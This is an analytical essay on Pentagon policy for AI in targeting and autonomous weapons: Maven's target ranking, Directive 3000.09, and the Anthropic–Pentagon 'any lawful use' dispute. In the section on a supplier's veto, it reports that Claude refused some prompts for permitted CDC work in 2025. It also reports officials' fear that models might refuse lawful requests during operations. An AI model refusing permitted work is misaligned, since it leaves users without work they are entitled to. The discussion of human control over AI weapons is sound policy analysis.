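Anthropic's terms and Cooper's statement both allow software to advise but reserve the final selection for a human. This distinction is easy to apply when an analyst asks for a summary of ten reports, but harder when the software also ranks the targets, matches weapons to them and drafts the order.

Suppose Maven holds 400 possible targets, and the staff have time to examine 60 before the aircraft leave. If a language model ranks the list, the officers choose among the first 60. A human selects every target that the aircraft strike, but the other 340 are excluded without anyone examining them. If a fixed formula ranks the targets, engineers can read the weight it gives to each factor. A language model told to rank by "strategic importance" has no such list of factors and weights, and a change in the wording of the instruction may change the order.

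Matching weapons to targets narrows the commander's choice further. A smaller bomb may leave the house next door undamaged but require an aircraft that is 40 minutes away. If the screen shows only the three fastest options, the commander may never consider the smaller bomb.

The wording of the draft order then shapes how the next reader sees the target. "Militia depot" and "warehouse that a militia used in May" could describe the same building, but only the second would prompt a lawyer to ask who uses it now. If one model wrote the summary, the ranking and the order, all three may repeat the same mistake, and an officer could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

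*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that ranking, framing and narrowing information constrains human judgment, so that a person can keep the authority to decide while becoming more of a supervisor. The essay reports no experiment, but this can happen even to a careful officer, since someone who closely studies all 60 targets on a list cut down from 400 still has not seen the other 340.

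One reply is that commanders have always depended on staff to rank targets, match them to weapons and draft plans. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports Palantir's view that targeting was a large bureaucratic process long before AI, and that the software compresses it. Stanley says that before Maven, people copied data between eight or nine systems, which also leads to mistakes. This is a good reason not to treat the older process as a standard of careful human choice. But the older process involved many more people, and when 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer have a chance to notice that a building is no longer a depot.

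Some design choices can help keep a system in an advisory role. Commanders can set the ranking criteria themselves, the screen can link each claim to the original report, and the software can show which candidates it left out and why. Klare's account suggests that Maven's users choose the types of target. It is unclear from public descriptions whether they also see which candidates the ranking left out.

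## What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's main rules on what a human must do before a weapon fires. It is an internal order to the armed services and defence agencies, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that some senators want to legislate. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

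Directive 3000.09 sets conditions that autonomous weapons have to meet. The Congressional Research Service points out that it prohibits neither their development nor their use, although news reports have sometimes described it as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who headed the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, also told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

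Horowitz also called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change". The Department of Defense said it revised the directive partly because directives must be reissued at certain intervals. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition says only "an operator", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person. In the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the heading of the review guidelines covered certain "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapons, while the 2023 heading mentions only autonomous ones. The new version also created a working group to support reviews and added the AI Ethical Principles, which the Pentagon had adopted in 2020.

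### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design and purchase to use in combat. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

The directive's most important exclusion for language models is the one for systems that are not weapons. It appears to cover Maven, which is a decision-support system. If an officer picks the 37th target on a list of 400 and fires a guided missile at it, the directive's testing rules apply to the missile and its controls, but apparently not to the language model that ranked the target.

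The exclusion of unarmed platforms has a similar effect. In the harbour example, the three unarmed search drones, taken on their own, are outside the directive, even though the fourth drone, which is armed, may depend on what they report.

### The judgment standard

The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not specify when a person must exercise that judgment. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from someone who planned the mission hours earlier. It also applies to the use of force as a whole, which may include many shots.

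The directive does not fix what level of human judgment is "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that called the word "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control.

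Suppose a commander learns at six in the morning that enemy attack boats are heading for a stretch of coast. The commander confirms that all civilian boats are in port, then sends out armed drones to attack anything moving faster than 25 knots within a marked area until eight. The drones destroy four boats without contacting anyone. Nobody approved the four attacks individually, but this can still satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment, because a person chose the weapon, the place, the hours and the kind of target after checking for civilian boats.

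If the commander had sent the same drones into a shipping lane without checking, they might have attacked a fast passenger ferry. Sending them that way would have breached the directive, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

There is a good argument for flexible wording. The Phalanx has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a crew that had to approve every burst would often be too late, while officers planning tomorrow's air strike have time to approve each bomb. But flexible wording also makes violations hard to prove. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague. In practice,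 much depends on what the officials who test and approve a weapon will accept.

### Testing, limits and training

The directive is more specific about how a weapon must perform. Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For the harbour drones, this would mean tests with jammed radio links, decoys and attack boats disguised as fishing boats. Testers must also analyse emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated, which is difficult with a language model because testers cannot list everything it might output.

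A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon could comply while operating for an hour in one harbour or for a month along a whole coast, provided that the commander intended this and the weapon had passed tests for that use.

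Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

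Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers who change its software must check that they have not weakened critical safety features. New operating states can require further tests. An operating state is what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or waiting with its weapon locked. Conventional software can have a table of every way it moves between states, which helps engineers decide what to test again, but a language model has no such table for the orders it interprets. A new version may therefore handle familiar orders as before but misread another order.

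These retesting rules apparently did not apply when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven this year, because Maven is not itself a weapon. They would apply if engineers replaced the model in an orchestrator that counted as part of a weapon system.

The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology, to a degree that depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. Investigators could use a log of the officer's words, the model's task list and the officer's confirmation to reconstruct what happened in the harbour, but not to determine why the model took "the harbour" to mean only the inner basin.

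Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Pentagon must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They can change a rule-based program line by line. If the weapon uses a language model from an outside company, they can quickly reword the instructions or block certain outputs, but they may depend on the supplier to retrain the model.

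Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and controls that show which actions the operator takes and which the system takes. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do and make sure they understand its limits under realistic conditions. For example, an officer using the harbour orchestrator would need to know that the model makes up a speed threshold if the order does not contain one.

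A weapon could meet all these requirements and still choose its own targets. People test it, set its limits, learn how it behaves and decide to launch it. After launch, the directive requires more human input only if the weapon cannot stay within the commander's limits, and even then the weapon may end the attack instead.

### The AI Ethical Principles and the 2026 audit

A weapon that uses AI must also comply with the Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles. People remain responsible for AI and must use it with appropriate judgment and care. The Pentagon must take steps to minimise unintended bias, and its personnel must understand the technology well enough to trace how it works. AI must be reliable within "explicit, well-defined uses". The Pentagon must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The last principle does not specify how, so a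 timer that makes a drone land might be sufficient when the drone is out of radio contact.

The reliability principle is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single defined use. The Pentagon would have to define one, such as turning spoken orders into task lists for six named types of vehicle, and test the model for that use. Good results in those tests would not justify using the same model to rank targets.

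In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare report on how AI projects apply such guidelines. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different weapon or tool. The projects used AI for tasks such as identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. The GAO compared them with six tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

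Most of the projects had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. Finding risks is one purpose of a review, so that figure is less worrying than it may sound.

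Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole Pentagon, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came from a memo and were not rules, although people building AI for the Pentagon understood them to be important. The tenets matter more for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the Pentagon later organised around the same tenets. The directive also requires a monitoring regime before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. If any of the three projects whose officials were unsure about monitoring is such a weapon, its team will have to settle that question before senior officials can approve it for fielding.

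One reason for the gaps may be a shortage of staff who know the guidelines. Officials told the GAO that better access to such staff would make the guidelines easier to follow. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division received authorisation in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and clarify the duties and meeting schedules of the office overseeing this work. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

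### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post, so his approval is required for development.

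At that stage the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that training and monitoring are in place, and that lawyers have completed their review.

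A working group advises the three officials. Its members come from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving military personnel, so an engineer from the company that built the language model cannot be a member.

The review begins fairly late. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or, for the largest programmes, at a later acquisition milestone, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Prototype trials such as those in the Orchestrator Prize Challenge can therefore apparently take place before any senior official has to approve anything, but a prototype put into operational use counts as fielded.

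Many weapons are exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. The Phalanx fits this description. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. Except for semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning military equipment and supplies. Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of why the exemption applies.

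An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. It is unclear how this would work for a language model that its developer updates several times a year. Officials could treat each new version as a substantially different algorithm or approve a range of versions in advance.

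In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes both rounds of approval, so senior officials would not have to check the test results before troops used the weapon. The judgment standard and the general testing rules would still apply.

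Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon uses this process. A spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The available accounts do not show how many weapons the officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver.

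Just Security argues that the directive, read naturally, means the US military does not currently authorise deploying any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It adds that no reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon has not said so directly. The conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from the directive, because the three officials could approve such a weapon without announcing it. Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, is one candidate for a future review.

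### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

Congress has added reporting duties through its annual defence acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires a comprehensive report each year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

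The act for 2026 extended these duties to waivers. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to report each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon or technology, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law also requires the annual reports to cover legal reviews.

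The notices about waivers and changes come after the decision, so a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees heard of its waiver. None of the three duties lets Congress block anything, although members could respond by cutting funds. The duty to report waivers also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by replacing Directive 3000.09. But if a future version exempted more weapons from review, fewer would need a waiver, and Congress would hear about fewer individual cases.

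### One group of drones, three orders

The harbour example shows how these categories work. Suppose the officer now commands a group of armed drones that can find boats, measure their speed and attack them. Only the order changes, not the equipment.

| Order | Who picks the individual boat | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Engage this boat" | The officer, by touching it on the map | Semi-autonomous | Not needed for a weapon that works only this way |
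| "Engage any fast boat in this area" | The software | Autonomous | Needed |
| The same order, with an operator able to halt each attack | The software, unless the operator steps in | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed, unless a defensive exemption applies |

Semi-autonomous drones ordered to "engage this boat" can track it, choose when to fire and steer themselves to it, provided that an operator chose the boat as the target.

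An order to engage "any fast boat" is different because it describes a type of target. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group", which the Department of Defense defines as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class or type of target does not qualify, even if the order confines the drones to a small area. If the officer had circled five boats on the map and said "engage those", the drones would be semi-autonomous.

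The five boats may not stay together. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem is worse at sea, because a boat doing 35 knots covers more than 20 kilometres in 20 minutes, and another boat of the same type could easily have entered the area by then. The directive does not specify how closely a group must stay together to still count as the group the officer selected.

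Adding an operator who can halt each attack makes the weapon operator-supervised, but it is still an autonomous weapon. The drones would probably be exempt from the senior review if they were protecting a staffed naval base from a sudden rush of explosive, uncrewed boats, but they would not be exempt if they were hunting enemy boats far out at sea. It is less clear whether the exemption applies to attacks on crewed boats, because it covers only materiel targets. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to a separate Pentagon dictionary and does not explain how it applies to a vessel with people aboard.

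The operator also needs a working radio link. An operator-supervised weapon must let the operator stop an engagement even when the system fails, and the directive's glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Drones that keep attacking after an enemy cuts the link therefore do not seem to fit the definition. They would have to hold fire until contact returned.

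Because this group can carry out all three orders, it needs the senior review even if the officer only says "engage this boat". The review covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but only if the autonomous mode is intended, and that intention can be expressed through software settings and written procedures. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission while an operator supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether the drone engages each target. The directive bars commanders from changing how they use such a weapon without the necessary approval, but in some designs the change may take only a few seconds.

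### When a language model interprets the order

The table covers only cases in which everyone knows which boat the officer meant. If a language model has to work out which boat that was, it is less clear whether an operator selected the target. The directive's 2023 text does not address orders that software must interpret, but its definitions help with some cases.

Suppose the officer says "engage the grey boat at the pier" and only one grey boat is there. The officer has identified it, and the model has done much the same job as a touchscreen that turns a tap into coordinates, so it should not matter that the order was in words.

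Now suppose there are two grey boats and the model chooses the nearer one. The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The officer's words fit both boats, so the model identified the one to attack. Under the directive, an operator must be a person, so a sailor can be one and a language model can't. This distinguishes the model's choice from a sailor's interpretation of a vague order, which nobody would say takes control of the ship away from the officer.

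If an officer says "boat two" and the software records "boat ten," a drone could attack a boat other than the one the operator selected. The directive calls such an attack an unintended engagement. The error does not make the weapon autonomous, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what the operator has selected. The senior review therefore would not apply, and the ordinary tests would have to show how often such errors occur.

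Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the orchestrator highlight the boat the model has chosen and keep the weapon locked until the officer confirms the choice. The officer would then be selecting an individual target, regardless of how the model had interpreted the words. This would satisfy the definition even if the officer confirmed after only a glance.

The definitions may leave a larger gap when one company sells the drones and another sells the software that commands them. The drone maker could call its drones semi-autonomous because each attacks only the target it receives, while the software maker could call its product planning software because it carries no explosive. To close this gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon count any software agent as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention,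 even when it only sends commands to munitions.

The existing glossary addresses part of this concern. If software picks the boat and no person confirms it, no operator has selected the target, so the drone that attacks it is not acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, whatever its maker calls it. The CSIS proposal would also clearly subject the orchestrator itself to testing and review. Just Security favours a smaller update, but it also finds it unclear how the current definitions would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

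### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which promotes faster use of AI in national security and orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the Pentagon must also review the directive every year. Small Wars Journal says the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A revision could do that by tightening the rules on who may order an attack, or by leaving more to commanders and less to reviewers in Washington.

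A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a hurried revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text appears not to cover. He also asked about safeguards for civilians in countries that host US forces, briefings for allies, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

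In two of the questions, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk of an adversary deliberately manipulating an autonomous weapon and, if so, to see the assessment. US forces depend on other countries for access to bases and airspace. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in one of those countries, its government might withdraw that access, so an adversary would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Even a commander who cares mainly about speed therefore has a practical reason to test weapons against adaptive adversaries, as the directive requires.

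No revised text is publicly known as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. It would have had to notify the defence committees of a new version within 30 days, but not the public. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command's planners were due to send implementation guidance to the forces by 4 December, so work on fielding drones is moving ahead while the only public rules are those from 2023.

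Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can compare the two versions. When it does, the glossary will matter as much as the sentence on human judgment. If the Pentagon expanded the definition of a specific target group to include a general class of targets, a drone ordered to "engage any fast boat in this area" would count as a semi-autonomous weapon. The drones could then go into service without the senior review, even if the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" kept the same wording.

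## The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a company's language model for every purpose the law allows, without asking the company. Its main defenders are Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. They argue that elected leaders should decide how the military fights and that the military already has its own rules, including Directive 3000.09. They also argue that a supplier's limits could endanger troops, and that some defences have to act faster than a person can.

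### Who decides how force is used

On 27 February 2026 President Trump posted that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF and the tremendous leaders I appoint", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should determine the destiny of the armed forces.

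The argument behind these posts is serious. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces through the defense secretary and the officers below. Congress writes the laws and controls the money. If a war goes badly, voters can remove the people who ordered it, but they cannot remove the chief executive of Anthropic. A company that writes limits into its contracts therefore takes over part of a public decision without answering to the public. This holds even if the limit is wise, because a company that can rule out autonomous weapons this year could rule out a particular war the next. Semafor reported in January that the Pentagon thinks the military should decide how to use a model, as it does with any other weapon or technology it buys.

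Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides disagree about whether a company makes a military decision when it declines to supply a product for one purpose. A truck maker that refuses to mount guns on its trucks does not command the army, which can buy armed trucks elsewhere. The Pentagon's argument is stronger when the military has no other supplier, and until late February Anthropic had the only frontier model on the classified networks.

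Congress is also elected, so democratic authority is broader than the Pentagon's discretion. Michael seemed to accept this in the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), where he said "If Congress wants to act, great" and that the department would meanwhile follow the law and its own policies.

### The rules that already bind the military

The Pentagon argues that federal law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that internal policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons, so a contract need not repeat either limit. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*.

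This is less reassuring for weapons than for surveillance. The Pentagon cannot repeal a statute, but it can rewrite Directive 3000.09 or waive parts of it. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit a use that breaks Pentagon policy but no law. The supplier would have no grounds to object, and only the Pentagon could enforce the policy.

Much also depends on the lawyers who judge what is lawful. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation. That month, he also said that military lawyers should give sound constitutional advice and not act as "roadblocks". The dismissals make it harder for the Pentagon to ask outsiders for trust, though they do not show that the military has since broken the law.

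### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

Hegseth had made the clause official policy on 9 January in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum. It directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

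The clause appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, whether the model drafts letters or commands drones.

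The memorandum also requires the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. If one of those models is part of a weapon, that leaves little time for the retesting that Directive 3000.09 can require after a software change. Hegseth's reason for the hurry was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

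AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memorandum does not define the word, and in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates it could also mean agreement among offices. If Hegseth meant the researchers' sense, the claim is plausible for some uses and doubtful for others. A staff officer who waits a year for a better summarising tool goes a year without its help, and mistakes in a summary are often easy to correct, but nobody can undo a drone's attack on the wrong boat. The memorandum offers no evidence that the balance between the risks of delay and error is the same in both cases.

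Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, arguing that the memorandum "apparently removed" the directive's human-judgment requirement for autonomous weapons.

The text does not support that reading. It does not mention human judgment or Directive 3000.09, let alone cancel either. Later documents also treat the directive as still in force. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, and a week later Senator Gallego described it as the core Pentagon policy on the subject since January 2023.

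Human Rights Watch's concern was better supported than its conclusion. Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. Michael was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding. Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement with its own waiver procedure, controlled by the deputy secretary of defense. The memorandum leaves open whether the board could bypass that procedure. The requirement for human judgment therefore survived, but Hegseth gave officials who want to move faster a new way to challenge the rules around it.

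### A supplier's veto during an operation

Michael's most practical argument is about troops who depend on a model in combat. Fortune reported that after hearing Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid in Venezuela, Michael worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such operation and that "we left our people at risk". In Pirate Wires (2026), he said Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail to stop an operation. Anthropic called this account of its exchange with Palantir false.

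The most alarming way a supplier could let troops down is by switching off or altering a model already in use. Michael told All-In that Anthropic held the "control plane", the software that manages the running model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic's head of public sector testified that the company could not access, change or shut down a model on the classified systems, and Michael did not dispute this in a later declaration. By August the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic's limits on the model's use existed only in the contract, and the company could not directly see how the military used the model.

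A refusal could also come from the model itself, because developers train models to decline some requests. Parloff (2026), who followed a July hearing live, reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the government's lawyer compared a model with a rifle. The lawyer argued that the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification but cannot inspect a frontier model that way, and that any update could contain a new, undisclosed guardrail. The lawyer's example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts for permitted work in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

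This argument is stronger than the one about remote shutdown, since a refusal that only delays a health agency by an afternoon could deprive a unit under fire of its only warning. But the argument applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque models. A contract clause would not remove the danger, because a company could agree to any lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses an unusual but lawful request as an unintended effect of its training. The military would have to find such refusals by testing each version before troops rely on it.

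Finally, a supplier could end the contract or stop providing new versions. That would not stop an operation already under way, but the Pentagon needed months to move its classified work from Claude to other models. Michael therefore wants several suppliers on identical terms. A second model is a full backup only if the military may use it for the same jobs as the first. If all the suppliers excluded the same use, having several would not help.

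### Golden Dome and autonomy graded by risk

Michael argued that some decisions leave no time for a human, using the example of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, which is to include weapons in space. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his scenario, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. At five times the speed of sound, the missile would cover roughly 150 kilometres in that time. It may release decoys, and an operator may be unable to tell by eye which object carries the warhead. AI could sort the warhead from the decoys and choose an interceptor suited to its path.

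Michael considers this a fairly low-risk use of autonomy, because the engagement takes place in space and the target is an attacking weapon. The same reasoning applies to a laser that protects a base full of sleeping soldiers from a swarm of drones. If the laser misses, Michael said, it only misses a drone. The military would accept less risk in a densely populated area, and the Pentagon was developing procedures for each kind of situation. Michael said in March that if a system posed a real risk to civilians, the department would not consider it ready to launch.

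Grading autonomy by risk is sensible, and Directive 3000.09 already does it to some extent. A base-defence laser with a supervising operator would probably be exempt from senior review, as the Phalanx is. But Michael's grades depend on the weapon identifying its target correctly. The laser could hit a friendly aircraft, and an interceptor could mistake a peaceful rocket launch for an attack. Michael mentioned a Kuwaiti aircraft hitting a misidentified American one as an example of an error that better technology might prevent.

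The missile example is good evidence that some defences need automation, but weaker evidence that they need a language model. Sorting warheads from decoys is a narrow task, and engineers can train a specialised classifier to do it from radar and infrared data. If a language model took two seconds to answer, the missile would travel another three kilometres in that time. A language model might still be useful before an attack, for instance in writing the software or planning where to place interceptors.

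Anthropic did not insist on forbidding this use, either. By Michael's own account, the company offered exceptions for both the missile and the drone swarm. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Washington Post that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The two sides dispute whether Amodei told officials to call the company whenever they needed another exception. Michael says that about 20 people heard him say it, while Anthropic has called the story "patently false". If Amodei did say it, Michael was right that a defence with only 90 seconds to respond cannot depend on calling a company for an exception.

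Michael's broader objection, which does not depend on that conversation, is that the Pentagon employs about three million people and its officials cannot foresee every use they will need over the next 20 years. If the contract forbids a category of use and lists the exceptions, any use in that category that nobody thought to list stays forbidden until the company agrees to change the contract. Under "any lawful use", unforeseen lawful uses are permitted from the start. This is an advantage when the Pentagon faces a new kind of attack on a base, but it also permits a new way for a drone to choose human targets, unless a law or the Pentagon's own policy prevents it.

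### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended much of this reasoning to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal described the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Trump blamed earlier administrations for slow adoption and "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

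The memorandum includes a rule against the kind of mid-operation veto that Michael feared. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. No company may make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", so it is unclear how the rule applies to a use restriction that exists only in a contract. A company with no access to the running model cannot physically prevent its use, but a government lawyer could argue that a contractual right to object is also a way to prevent use.

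Companies have good reason to assume the stricter reading. Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law permits, both the contracts and the subcontracted work of companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

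Trump also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a language model cannot be part of it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable "at every level of command" for the obligations listed just before that provision, which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. That provision does not specify who is accountable for a mistaken strike, so that question has to be answered from the law of war, military law and Directive 3000.09.

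### Why the Pentagon refuses a written limit

On 26 February Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the military did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Anthropic was asking for a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon did not want such weapons, it might seem to lose nothing by agreeing.

One explanation is that Parnell was describing present intentions, and the Pentagon expects that it may want autonomous weapons later, when a contract would still bind it. Michael told CBS News that the department had to prepare for the future and for what China was doing, and would never promise "in writing to a company" that it would not be able to defend itself. He has also said that he needs a partner for autonomous weapons because "someday it'll be real".

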